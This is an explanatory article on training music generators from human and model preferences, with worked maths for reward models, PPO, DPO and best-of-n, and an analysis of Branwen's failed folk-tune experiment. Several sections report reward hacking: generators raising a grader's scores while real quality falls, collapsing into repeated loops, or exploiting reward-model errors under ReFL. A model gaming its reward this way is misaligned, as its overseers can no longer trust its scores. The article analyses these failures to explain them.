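A newer approach is to describe good music in words and have a model grade it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, wrote a rubric with seven criteria and gave it to audio-language models, which take in sound and text and answer in text. Matching the prompt counted for 25% of the grade. Style and instrumentation, structure and ending, and production quality counted for 15% each, and melody, rhythm and overall musicality for 10% each. The rubric described what to listen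 for under each criterion and what deserved a 0, 2, 5, 8 or 10.

They first used the grades to make preference pairs for a small version of MusicGen. For comparison, they made other sets of pairs using one automatic measure at a time: the CLAP score, a predictor of musicians' ratings or a predictor of audio quality. Training on any one measure improved it but made at least one of the others worse. Training on the rubric grades improved all three, regardless of which of three audio-language models did the grading. The gains were small, about 1% or less on the two predictors.

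The rubric worked better with a larger diffusion model, ACE-Step, and a training method in which new clips are graded as the generator changes. The best run raised both predictors' scores by about 5%. Seven listeners compared clips from this model and the untrained one, and preferred the trained model in 36 of 52 judgements, or 69%. The 95% interval is 48% to 89%, which just includes an even split. A simpler test gives a significant result (p = 0.008), but it assumes the 52 judgements are independent, which is not fully true when they come from only seven people.

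The results depended heavily on the grader. When one model had to score all seven criteria at once, it gave them identical scores for more than 98% of clips. Training on those scores made all three outside measures worse, even as the grader's own scores rose on every criterion. Having it score one criterion at a time fixed the problem. Another grader produced the largest gains on both predictors but lowered the CLAP score by a quarter to a third, perhaps because it favoured polished music that did not match the prompt.

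The rubric weakens the practical case for collecting ratings, because a developer may be able to improve a generator without asking listeners for preferences. But it may not overturn Branwen's view that nobody can write a reward for music. Wang, Yang and colleagues wrote the criteria and weights by hand, but the judgement still comes from a trained network. For example, the rubric awards top marks for melody that is "distinctive" and easy to recall, but it doesn't define these words in terms of notes or sound, so the grading model has to apply them using what it learned from its training data.

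### Where written rewards work and where they stop

Direct measurement works better than a rubric when a program can measure the quality. Wang, Yang and colleagues prompted ACE-Step for a particular tempo, key or set of instruments and trained it on either an audio analyser's measurement or a rubric grade. The table gives the best score each version reached.

| Requested quality | Before training | Trained on the measurement | Trained on the rubric |
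|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo (score from 0 to 1) | 0.27–0.28 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Key (share exactly right) | 4–5% | 13% | 5% |
| Instruments (score from 0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

The comparison favours the measurements, because the same analysers supplied the training reward and the final score. Even so, the rubric didn't help the model match the requested key. A test before training had already shown that the grader couldn't tell clips in the requested key from clips in another key.

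A handwritten reward works well for checking validity, such as whether a file is readable or a melody uses all the words of its lyric, and for enforcing strict forms such as the sonnet. It can also improve clarity by reducing noise or clashing notes, though a composer may want some of those clashes. These improvements are worthwhile, especially for a generator that makes many obvious mistakes.

Hand-written rules that check for mistakes can't rank pieces that have none. In Meng and colleagues' system, two melodies that pass all five checks count as equally good, even if one is memorable and the other isn't. A listener can still choose between them, which produces a preference pair that the rules can't.

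## How do ratings become a training signal?

Suppose a listener hears two such tunes, A and B, and prefers A. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, Branwen records this preference as the 256 tokens of each tune and a digit, 0 if the listener preferred the first tune and 1 if the second. His generator has about 117 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training has to use this digit and thousands of others to change the weights so that the generator composes more tunes with whatever qualities made the listener prefer A.

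Whether a developer trains a reward model first or goes straight to DPO, the same formula connects choices with scores.

### Choices or marks out of five

The listener could instead give each tune a mark from 1 to 5. A mark can carry more information than a choice between two tunes (up to 2.3 bits, compared with one), and it takes one hearing instead of two. But marks from different people, or from the same person on different days, are hard to compare. According to Broukhim and colleagues, people who mark items one at a time tend to judge each against those they have already heard rather than against a fixed standard. The same tune might get a 3 after an hour of good music and a 4 after an hour of bad music.

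Raters also use the scale differently. Suppose a strict rater, whose marks average 2.5, gives A a 3, and a generous rater, whose marks average 4.2, gives B a 4. B has the higher raw mark, although A scored above its rater's average and B scored below. One remedy is the z-score, which subtracts the rater's average from each mark and divides the result by the rater's standard deviation. If both standard deviations are 0.5, A gets +1 and B gets −0.4. *TangoFlux* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) used z-scores for its human ratings, in which at least four people marked each generated sound from 0 to 100. But z-scores are a fair comparison only if the raters heard equally good material, and they can't correct for a rater whose standard shifts during a session.

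A direct comparison largely avoids both problems, because the same person hears both tunes within a minute and applies the same standard to each. Broukhim and colleagues cite several studies in which people agreed more on comparisons than on marks. They also report that comparisons inferred from separate marks tend to give a weaker signal than direct ones.

Comparisons have drawbacks too. The listener must remember the first tune while hearing the second, which Branwen found impossible to do while reading. A choice also doesn't record how much better the winner was, so a near tie and an obvious win look the same in the data.

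Developers who have scores for several outputs can choose which to pair. In the rubric experiments, Wang and colleagues generated six clips per prompt and paired each of the best two with each of the worst two, dropping pairs whose scores were too close. *Tango 2* (2024), a paper on a diffusion model that makes sounds from written descriptions, also sets an upper limit on the gap in scores, so that the losing clip is not too obviously bad.

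### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives every tune a score s and predicts choices from the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

If A scores 0.4 more than B, the chance that the listener prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 60%. The chance is 50% when the gap is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 88% when it is 2. Adding 10 to every score would change none of these predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

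The model also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the gap between A's and C's scores is 0.8, so A should beat C 69% of the time. This assumes that quality lies on a single scale. A listener who pays attention to melody in one pair and rhythm in the next might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can represent those preferences.

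The reward model supplies the scores. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, a developer often starts from a copy of the fine-tuned generator and adds a final layer that outputs one number. The network processes A and B separately and produces a score for each. Its loss for the pair is

loss = −log P(winner preferred to loser)

Suppose the network scores tune A at 1.2 and tune B at 0.8. It then predicts a 60% chance that the listener will choose A. If the listener does, the loss is −log 0.60, or 0.51. If the listener chooses B, the loss is 0.91. Training raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability the network gave to the tune the listener rejected. That probability is 0.40 in the first case and 0.60 in the second, so surprising choices cause larger corrections. Branwen records a tie as one win for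 each tune, which fits this loss well because the sum of the two losses is smallest when the scores are equal.

One pair gives very little evidence of why A won. But the same weights score every tune, so if winners in many pairs share some quality that losers lack, the network can learn to give tunes with that quality higher scores, including tunes that nobody has rated. The network can also lower the loss by memorizing the rated tunes, and then its scores for new tunes will be poor.

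Branwen suspected that networks trained on pairs do just that, or that they learn circular preferences. A network that gives each tune a single number can't have circular preferences, because numbers can always be put in order, but the first worry still applies. He proposed using standard statistics to estimate a Bradley–Terry score for each rated tune, then training the network to predict those scores. This would work best if each tune appeared in several comparisons. His rating program used each tune in a batch only once, and the best-fitting score for a tune that has won its only comparison is infinite. He suggested avoiding this with a Bayesian model, which starts by assuming that extreme scores are unlikely.

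### Reward minus a penalty

Once the reward model is ready, its score for a tune x becomes the reward r(x). The developer then adjusts the generator to maximize

average reward − β × KL(generator || reference model)

Jaques and colleagues used this objective with their music-theory rules, with c in place of β. A larger β keeps the generator closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for outputs like those people have rated, and without a penalty the generator might produce one high-scoring piece over and over.

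This objective has an exact solution. The ideal generator gives each tune the probability

p*(x) = p_ref(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where p_ref(x) is the tune's probability under the reference model and Z is the total that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model can compose only three tunes: a dull one with a reward of 0, a decent one with a reward of 1 and a fine one with a reward of 2. With β = 1, their probabilities are multiplied by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing by the sum, 2.15, gives the third column.

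| | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull tune (reward 0) | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Decent tune (reward 1) | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Fine tune (reward 2) | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Average reward | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 |
| KL to the reference model | 0 | 0.30 | 1.06 |

With β = 1, training makes the good tune 7.4 times as common relative to the dull one, which matches the odds that a listener prefers it under the Bradley–Terry model. Halving β squares this factor to 55.

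The formula also shows that preference training can make rare good tunes common, but can't introduce tunes that the reference model would never compose. Those tunes have a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by any reward leaves it at zero.

The KL adds up over the tokens of a piece, so the same limit is stricter for a longer piece. The program that Ziegler and colleagues released adjusts β during training to hold the KL near a target, which was 6 for passages of 24 tokens, or 0.25 per token. Branwen thought the penalty was too harsh for music and raised the target to 25. But his tunes were 256 tokens long, so the target per token fell to about 0.10.

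Although the solution is known exactly, training is still needed because computing Z requires a sum over every possible tune. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10¹²⁰³ sequences of 256 tokens. The methods below all avoid computing this sum.

### Policy gradients

Policy gradient methods have the generator compose new tunes, score them with the reward model and make the high-scoring ones more probable. The original pair, A and B, isn't used again. A program can't directly calculate how a small change in the weights would improve a tune, because each token is a discrete choice, such as one pitch or another, with nothing in between.

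REINFORCE, the simplest version, gets around this by adjusting the probability of the whole tune. For each tune x that the generator composes, the weights change in proportion to

(r(x) − b) × ∇ log p(x)

Here ∇ log p(x) is the direction of weight change that raises the tune's log-probability fastest, and b is a baseline, usually the average reward. This works because x contributes p(x) × r(x) to the average reward, and the gradient of p(x) is p(x) × ∇ log p(x). The generator already draws x with probability p(x), so the average over many samples points in the direction that raises the average reward.

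In the three-tune example, the average reward is 0.5 at the start. A sample of the fine tune gets a weight of +1.5, which makes that tune more probable, and a sample of the dull tune gets −0.5, which makes it less probable. The baseline greatly reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the updates. If the rewards were 10, 11 and 12 and there were no baseline, every sample would get a large push upward, and the differences between tunes would show only after many samples.

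The program applies the KL penalty by subtracting β × log [p(x) / p_ref(x)] from each sample's reward. This lowers the reward for a tune that has become much more probable than it was under the reference model.

REINFORCE gives all 256 tokens the same credit, although one bar may have improved the tune and another weakened it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Ziegler and colleagues and Branwen used, adds a value function, another network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished tune. If the prediction rises after a bar, the tokens in that bar get more credit. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that in PPO the reward model's scores train both the generator and the value function.

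PPO also reuses each batch of tunes for several updates, but limits how much raising a token's probability can improve the training objective. With the common limit of 20%, if a favoured token had a probability of 0.30 when the generator drew it, raising that probability past 0.36 brings no further improvement. This prevents a few lucky samples from changing the generator too much.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value function. The generator produces a group of pieces from the same prompt, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from each piece's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 3 become −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. When all the pieces are about equally good, this division magnifies small differences that may only be errors in the reward model.

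Diffusion models can use a similar idea. Wang and colleagues trained ACE-Step with DiffusionNFT, which moves the model toward clips that score above their group's average and away from those that score below it.

These methods need a lot of computation. PPO uses four networks at once: the generator, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. On Branwen's two graphics cards, fitting the reward model took an hour at most, while a PPO run took up to a day. To fit the networks into memory, he cut the batch from 512 samples to 18. Other things being equal, an average over 18 samples is about five times as noisy as one over 512, so his generator got a noisier training signal than Ziegler and colleagues' generator did, regardless of any difference in the ratings.

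### DPO

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on A and B directly. They started from the exact solution above and solved it for the reward:

r(x) = β log [p*(x) / p_ref(x)] + β log Z

So any generator that is ideal for some reward also reveals that reward, apart from the unknown Z. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both tunes if they answer the same prompt. It therefore cancels:

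r(A) − r(B) = β log [p*(A) / p_ref(A)] − β log [p*(B) / p_ref(B)]

Everything on the right is something a program can calculate from the generator and the reference model. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the score gap and adjusts the generator to make the listener's actual choices as probable as possible:

loss = −log σ(β log [p(A) / p_ref(A)] − β log [p(B) / p_ref(B)])

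where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The generator now does the reward model's job as well as its own.

At the start, the generator and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for A and −1 for B. A has become 7.4 times as probable as it was, and B has fallen to 37% of its old probability. With β = 0.1, the difference is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3. The predicted chance that the listener prefers A is σ(0.3), or 57%, and the loss is 0.55. The 7.4-fold increase is spread over 256 tokens, so each token's probability rises by less than 1% on average.

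As with the reward model, the correction is stronger when the prediction is wrong. Here its strength is 0.43, and it would have been 0.57 if B had won. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with a simpler method that raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's without this weighting, which could produce degenerate text.

The paper that introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) tested it on language models with up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries of forum posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO). In a separate test, people preferred the DPO summaries to the PPO summaries 58% of the time. Training by maximum likelihood on only the preferred summaries gave no significant improvement, so the rejected ones seem to have been useful. These results may not carry over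 to tunes, because a model writing a summary has a source text to work from.

DPO takes much less compute than PPO because the generator doesn't generate any samples during training. The reference model's probabilities for each pair never change, so they can be calculated once in advance.

One weakness is that the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Values of −5 and −8 give the same loss as +2 and −1, although −5 means that A is less than 1% as probable as before. Training could therefore reduce the loss while making both tunes less likely and an unrated tune more likely. The loss also treats narrow and strong preferences the same. *HarmoniDPO* (2026), on generating sound for video, addresses this by including the size of the reward gap in the loss, which requires a score for each output and not just a choice between them.

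### DPO for diffusion models

A diffusion model doesn't provide the probabilities that DPO needs, because a finished clip could have come from the noise along countless paths. *Tango 2* derives a substitute. It defines the reward over the whole path from noise to clip, which leads to the same kind of formula as before but with log-ratios for paths. It then uses Jensen's inequality to replace the full path with an average over single steps, so a program can train on one randomly chosen step at a time. Finally, the program mixes noise into the finished clip instead of tracing the path the generator would have taken.

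After these approximations, a program needs only the errors that the models make when removing noise. It adds noise to the winning clip and measures the squared error of the generator's guess at that noise, e_w, and of the reference model's guess, e_w,ref. It does the same for the losing clip. The loss is

loss = −log σ(−β × [(e_w − e_w,ref) − (e_l − e_l,ref)])

So the generator should improve on the reference model more at cleaning up the winner than at cleaning up the loser. Suppose its error on the winner is 0.0001 lower than the reference model's and its error on the loser is 0.00005 higher. The bracket equals −0.00015. *Tango 2* sets β to 2,000, which turns this into 0.3, so the difference and the loss of 0.55 are the same as in the example with A and B. The large β makes up for the tiny differences in error, so it can't be compared with the 0.1 used for token-based generators.

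Training on 15,025 pairs took only about three and a half hours on two data-centre graphics cards (A100s), but CLAP scores rather than human judgements determined the winner of each pair. *DiffRhythm+* (2025) applies the same loss to full-length songs, also without asking listeners. It uses the best and worst outputs in each batch, as scored by networks that predict aesthetic ratings.

Hung and colleagues adapted the loss to flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the model predicts the direction from noise to clip. They confirmed that the loss can fall while the model gets worse at both the winning and losing clips. During training, the error rose on both, but faster on the losers. The model's scores still improved for several rounds. Adding the ordinary training loss on the winning clips slowed the rise in error and gave a better CLAP score.

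### New pairs or old ones

As the generator learns, a fixed set of pairs eventually becomes outdated, because it includes mistakes the generator no longer makes and lacks the ones it has started making. Hung and colleagues measured this effect over five rounds of training. When they reused the same pairs, the CLAP score began to fall after the second round. When they used the current model to generate 100,000 new clips for each round, five for each of 20,000 prompts, the score kept rising until the fourth.

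Their judge was CLAP, which could rank the new clips with little computation. With human judges, each round would need thousands more ratings. A reward model is useful here even with DPO, because it can label new pairs after people have stopped rating. *DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025) trained one on just 1,676 rated clips of generated music. Before every update, the diffusion model generated two new batches of clips, and a program divided them by score into a better and a worse set. *DRAGON* then updated the model with the diffusion version of DPO or with KTO, a related method that doesn't need paired clips. The paper reports that people heard an improvement in quality.

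The difference between DPO and policy gradients is therefore smaller than it first appears, because both can learn from new outputs if something can score them. Using DPO with fixed pairs avoids errors from a separate reward model, but the generator then can't learn from unrated pieces.

### Best-of-n

A developer can also leave the generator unchanged and use the reward model to choose among its outputs. In best-of-n, the generator composes n tunes, the reward model scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. With the three tunes above and n = 10, the listener gets the fine tune 65% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for the corpus that was 10% excellent. This is close to the 66% from training with β = 0.5.

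The gains shrink quickly as n grows. When Hung and colleagues used CLAP to choose among sounds, the average CLAP score rose from 0.480 with one sound to 0.494 with five, 0.499 with ten and 0.502 with fifteen. Almost two thirds of the improvement came from going from one sound to five. Rafailov and colleagues found that dialogue stopped improving at about 128 samples, and that DPO did as well or better without the extra samples.

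Best-of-n can also move only a limited distance from the reference model. The KL between the selected outputs and the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10. Reaching the target of 6 that Ziegler and colleagues used would take about 1,100 samples for every finished passage. Policy gradients can go that far, and they need the extra computation only once, during training. The limit on best-of-n may be an advantage, though, when the reward model is unreliable.

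More elaborate programs search while composing the piece. Herremans and Roy describe Text2midi-InferAlign, which explores different continuations of a MIDI piece as branches of a tree. It scores them with a weighted sum of how well they match the description and how consistent their harmony is, and also tries rewording the description. This raised the CLAP score by 29.4% without retraining. This kind of search can abandon a bad opening early, whereas best-of-n finishes all n pieces. However, the search needs scores that are meaningful for unfinished music.

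### Expert iteration

Best-of-n takes n times as much computation for every piece. Expert iteration does the extra sampling during training instead. The developer generates many tunes, selects those the reward model scores highest, and retrains the generator on them by maximum likelihood. The improved generator then produces the next collection. This uses only ordinary training, which is more stable than PPO, and people can check the selected tunes before the generator learns from them.

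Repeated selection can eliminate variety. If the generator learns to imitate the best-of-ten selections perfectly, it will compose the fine tune 65% of the time after one round. After a second round, that rises to more than 99.9%, and the other two tunes practically disappear. The basic method has no equivalent of a KL penalty, so the developer has to limit the number of rounds, select less strictly or mix in some of the original training music.

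Rafailov and colleagues' result for training on winning summaries alone is not strong evidence against expert iteration, because each winner is only the better of two. In the three-tune example, the fine tune is the better of two draws 19% of the time and the best of ten 65% of the time. A reward model makes the stricter selection practical, provided its scores are right.

### Backpropagating through the reward model

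Policy gradients treat the reward model as a black box that takes in a tune and returns a number. But the reward model is a neural network, so a program can also calculate how that number would change if each part of the tune changed slightly. Programs normally use this calculation, called backpropagation, to adjust a network's weights and reduce its errors. Here the reward model's weights stay fixed, and the program adjusts either the tune or the generator.

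Branwen argued for adjusting the piece itself. A program would start with a tune, calculate which changes would raise its score, make them and repeat. It could revise the beginning in light of the ending, which a generator that works from left to right can't do. It could also start from many different tunes at once, whereas each of his PPO runs tended to settle on one kind of tune. A developer who still wanted a generator could then train one on the improved tunes by maximum likelihood.

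The main obstacle is that notes are discrete. The program changes the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network, and it may end at a point between two tokens that corresponds to neither. Branwen notes that similar attempts with language models have run into this problem, though he mentions a small 2023 experiment that seems to have overcome it.

Recordings are easier because sound is continuous. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe DITTO, which adjusts the random noise a diffusion model starts from, without changing the model's weights, until the finished clip has a requested property, such as a certain melody or loudness curve. Because the generator still produces the clip, the result is more likely to sound like music than if the program altered the sound directly. However, each adjustment requires generating the clip and backpropagating through all the generation steps,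 which takes a lot of memory. DITTO became fast enough for interactive use only with a generator that needs fewer steps.

Adjusting the generator's weights instead makes the improvement permanent. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a song generator from Alibaba in *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* that uses both DPO and this method, which they call ReFL. They collected human preferences on musicality, lyric accuracy and agreement with the prompt, and trained a reward model for each.

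They used DPO first because it trains the model at every noise level, including the early steps that settle a song's overall structure. But they thought a pair of songs gives only a rough indication of how either should change. ReFL gives a more precise direction but works only in the last steps, when little noise is left, so it mostly improves details. They also found that the generator could exploit the reward model's mistakes more easily with ReFL.

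That risk arises because backpropagation calculates which changes raise the score, whether or not a listener would approve of them. Best-of-n can find a tune with an undeserved high score only by chance. Backpropagation also requires a differentiable reward, while the approach of Bai and colleagues needs only the scores, so it can use FAD or even direct human judgements.

### What the methods cost when ratings are few

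All these methods can use the same few thousand answers, but they need very different amounts of computation.

| Method | Networks used in training the generator | New pieces during training | Cost of each finished piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Generator, reference model, reward model, value function | Many | One generation |
| GRPO | Generator, reference model, reward model | Many, in groups | One generation |
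| DPO on fixed pairs | Generator, reference model | None | One generation |
| Best-of-n | None | None | n generations and n scores |
| Expert iteration | Generator, reward model | Many | One generation |
| Backpropagation into the piece | None | None | Many rounds of revision |
| Backpropagation into the generator | Generator, reward model | Many | One generation |

With a small set of ratings, best-of-n is a sensible first step because it tests the reward model before anyone spends days training a generator. The developer can play listeners a random tune and the one the reward model scores highest out of ten, without telling them which is which. If listeners don't prefer the selected tune, the reward model probably hasn't learned what they like, and training the generator to raise the same scores is unlikely to help. If they do prefer it, expert iteration can train the generator to produce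 tunes of similar quality without making ten each time.

DPO is a good choice when all the ratings have already been collected. It works best if the pairs came from the generator itself or a very similar one, because the formula compares the generator with a reference model that should resemble the source of the pairs. When the pairs came from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the reference model on the preferred output in each pair.

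PPO and GRPO make more sense when people can keep rating. As the generator improves, its tunes become less like the ones the reward model learned from, and new ratings can correct the model's scores. Without new ratings, a long run depends more and more on the reward model's rough predictions about unfamiliar music. Backpropagation into the generator depends on those predictions even more directly, so it needs either a larger set of ratings or a short run that stops while listeners still hear an improvement.

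## What happened when one person rated thousands of tunes?

Between November 2019 and January 2020, Branwen spent dozens of hours rating folk tunes, but he liked the resulting generator's tunes no better than those of the one he started with. The failure needs explaining because he had an adequate generator, published code and plenty of patience.

### The generator before any ratings

In October 2019 Branwen had trained the smallest GPT-2 model on tunes in ABC notation. *GPT-2 Folk Music*, his account of that work, describes several versions. He trained the first on 48,064 transcriptions from The Session, a website where people share Irish tunes. With more training the loss fell below 0.09 per token, but by then the generator was copying long stretches from The Session, so he went back to a version with a loss of about 0.13. He trained the last version on 205,304 different tunes, many of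 them from a second site, ABCnotation.com. That training took a week in early December, when he was already collecting ratings.

During the early ratings, the generator kept putting stray spaces into its notation, which spoiled the tune or made it unplayable. Branwen couldn't choose these tunes even when the music was good, because that would have rewarded invalid notation. Hundreds of ratings against the spaces made no difference.

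His collaborator Shawn Presser suspected that GPT-2's vocabulary was causing the errors. Its tokens were designed for English, where most words follow a space, and the generator may have had trouble writing correct notation with them. ABC tunes don't need spaces, so Branwen deleted every space from the training data with a one-line command and trained the generator again. The errors stopped. He had already spent some of his listening time on them, and hundreds of ratings had not fixed them.

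### Twenty-three rounds

For the preference training, Branwen adapted the code that OpenAI had released with its experiments on fiction and summaries. The public version worked only with the smallest GPT-2 model and required all the ratings before training began. Branwen therefore worked in rounds, rating a batch of tunes, training on all the ratings so far and generating new tunes to rate. He completed about 23 rounds.

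OpenAI had recommended much the same schedule after trying to collect ratings continuously while the generator trained. That setup was hard to debug, and the researchers often noticed careless ratings only after a training run had finished.

Branwen's hardware was much weaker than the code's designers had assumed. He had two consumer graphics cards with 11 gigabytes of memory each, so he had to cut the batch to 18 tunes. When the company Hugging Face later reran OpenAI's code for *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), it could run the code unmodified only on a machine with eight 32-gigabyte cards.

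He listened to about ten seconds of each tune and made about 200 comparisons an hour. That is 18 seconds per comparison, slightly less than two full clips take to play, so he must often have decided before the clips ended. The final set held 7,429 hand-rated pairs, or roughly 320 per round. Each tie counts as two pairs, so he made somewhat fewer separate judgements. Each round took about an hour and a half of listening, followed by up to a day of PPO.

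A program added more pairs by marking tunes down for formal faults such as invalid notation. This brought the total to 25,508 pairs, of which about 18,100 (71%) did not come from a listener.

Branwen had also begun with poems, but gave them up after a few rounds. They were slow to rate, and because they had no common fault, each rating gave the reward model little that applied to other poems. The tunes seemed to be improving more, and he put his remaining time into those.

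### Tunes that collapsed into one figure

The PPO runs repeatedly collapsed. The generator would settle on a short musical figure and repeat it to the end of the tune, in one output after another. No listener would have chosen these tunes, so the reward model was evidently scoring them too high. Ratings in the next round could train it to score that figure lower, but a later run could collapse again. Collapse also wasted listening time, since comparing two copies of the same figure can only produce a tie.

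The loosened KL penalty was an obvious suspect, but when Branwen restored the stricter one, the collapses continued.

Some arithmetic shows how that could happen. If a generator produces only one tune, its KL is −log of the probability that the reference model gives to that tune. If the tune is an eight-token figure repeated to fill 256 tokens, the reference model might give each token a probability of 0.3 the first time through, 0.7 for the next two repeats and 0.98 after that, because the repetition makes each token easier to predict. The KL is then about 20. For an ordinary tune of the same length, at a loss of 0.13 per token, it would be about 33. So the penalty is smaller for collapsing into a loop than for always playing one good tune, and the loop's KL is within the loosened target of 25.

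A target of 6 is stricter and, once enforced, would allow the loop in only about a third of outputs. But the released code enforces its target gradually. According to Hugging Face, β starts at 0.15, which would take 3 points off the loop's reward. The code scales the reward model's scores so that the reference model's outputs have a standard deviation of 1. If the reward model mistakenly scores a loop four standard deviations above average, the loop gains 4 points and loses 3, so producing it still increases the reward.

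If the KL is too high, the code raises β by at most 0.2 × (batch size / 10,000) per batch. With batches of 512, β can double in 68 updates. With batches of 18, doubling takes about 1,900 updates, and the generator may have collapsed long before then. These figures assume that Branwen didn't change those settings. Whatever the exact cause, a KL penalty only discourages the generator from exploiting the reward model's mistakes and doesn't correct them.

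### The blind test

At the end, Branwen compared tunes from the preference-trained generator with tunes from the original one, without knowing which was which. The trained generator won 93 of 210 comparisons. He reports this as 46%, but 93 divided by 210 is 44%.

The 95% interval runs from about 38% to 51%. It just includes an even split, so the result is consistent with training having no effect or making the generator moderately worse. A large gain is very unlikely. If the trained generator's true win rate had been 60%, the chance of 93 wins or fewer would have been a few in a million. At 55%, it would have been about one in a thousand.

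This is more damaging because the judge was Branwen, who had supplied the ratings himself. If the reward model had learned anything personal about his taste, he was the listener most likely to hear it. In the corresponding test of vivid description in fiction, raters preferred Ziegler and colleagues' trained generator 86% of the time.

Branwen felt that the trained generator repeated itself less. Both can be true if the trained generator also lost some variety or charm, or if the original repeated itself too rarely for the change to matter much.

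The test also covers only one final generator, and reinforcement learning is erratic. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a generator on 2,500 ratings for descriptive writing, it did badly, and they attributed this to chance in the training run, not the number of ratings. Branwen's last run may also have been unlucky, but the repeated earlier collapses make bad luck a less satisfying explanation.

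### What could explain the failure

Branwen thought the most likely cause was too few ratings, but he also suspected his settings and the way he had paired the tunes. His experiment differed from the successful one on fiction in many other ways too.

| | Ziegler and colleagues, descriptive fiction | Branwen, folk tunes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the generator | 774 million | About 117 million |
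| Start of each output | A passage of 32 to 64 tokens, shared by all the options | Only "X:" |
| Length of each output | 24 tokens | Up to 256 tokens |
| Each rating | Best of four | Better of two |
| What raters looked for | Vivid description | Whatever the listener liked |
| Source of the ratings | Paid raters | One listener, plus a program |

Branwen may have collected too few ratings. The fiction experiment needed only 5,000, fewer than Branwen collected, but each was a choice among four samples, which can carry twice as much information as a choice between two. The fiction task may also have been much easier to learn. Ziegler and colleagues point out that language models can learn to recognize sentiment from very few labelled examples, because pretraining has already taught them most of what they need. The same may be true of vivid description. But there is no reason to expect that predicting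 the next note teaches a network which of two reels Branwen would enjoy more.

They used 60,000 ratings for their summaries. They also tested the smallest GPT-2 with a simulated rater, a program that always chose the more positive text. They needed 20,000 to 60,000 of its answers to do nearly as well as a generator trained directly on the program's scores. Human taste in folk music is less consistent than this program and harder to predict, so a shortage of ratings is a credible explanation. The blind test can't confirm it, because it covers only one amount of training data. It would be more informative to train reward models on 2,000, 4,000 and 7,000 of the pairs and test each on pairs it had not seen. If accuracy were still rising at 7,000, more ratings would probably help.

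Branwen's tunes had only the characters "X:" in common, so he might have to compare a slow waltz in G with a fast polka in E flat. If he preferred the polka, his choice didn't indicate whether the reason was the speed, the key or a well-shaped ending. Comparing two continuations of the same eight bars would have narrowed this down. A reward model trained on unrelated tunes might learn to score polkas higher, and the generator would then drift toward polkas.

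Tunes with a shared opening would have given clearer lessons, but Branwen would have made more mistakes in rating them. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) prove under fairly general assumptions that raters label more pairs correctly when the two outputs answer different prompts, because the difference in quality tends to be larger. In one of their examples, raters get about 67% of the pairs right, and doubling the spread in quality raises this to 78%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) likewise notes that raters agree less when two responses are similar in quality, and that a pair probably needs some contrast to be useful. Branwen never tried shared openings, so his data can't show whether the clearer lessons would have outweighed the extra mistakes.

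PPO has many settings, and the runs were so slow that Branwen could test few of them. Hugging Face found that even small details can matter. Two standard software libraries put a tiny constant in slightly different places in the Adam optimizer, and swapping one library's version for the other made the generator's early movement, measured by an approximate KL, six times as large. In an informal test, leaving out the step that applies the sampling temperature also made the KL rise too fast and the results deteriorate. With the smallest GPT-2, the two versions of Adam still performed about equally well in the end, and serious trouble appeared only with a much larger GPT-2.

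In the same work, Hugging Face reproduced OpenAI's learning curves on the fiction tasks almost exactly, which makes a basic bug in OpenAI's code less likely. The code was less dependable on summaries, where Hugging Face found training slow and brittle, with rewards that rose while the outputs got worse.

The code's reward model suits fiction better than tunes because it takes its score from the last position in a sequence of fixed length. Branwen filled out short tunes with a padding character, so their scores came from a position in the padding. A network can learn to base the score on the tune before the padding, but the amount of padding also reveals the tune's length, which is an easy and misleading clue to quality. The original code also keeps generating to the full length after a piece has ended. Unless Branwen changed this, the reward model may have been scoring tunes during PPO with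 the beginning of another tune attached, which did not occur in the rated tunes it was trained on.

Since 71% of the pairs came from a program, the reward model could look accurate without learning any taste. If it got every automatic pair right and guessed on the rest, it would be right 85% of the time. Once the generator reliably wrote valid notation, those pairs could no longer help the reward model choose between two tunes. Some of the hand ratings probably taught syntax too, because Branwen had rejected good tunes that contained stray spaces.

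This cause would be the easiest to test. Someone could train one reward model on all 25,508 pairs and another on only the 7,429, then compare how well they predict hand ratings left out of both training sets. If they did equally well, the automatic pairs were harmless.

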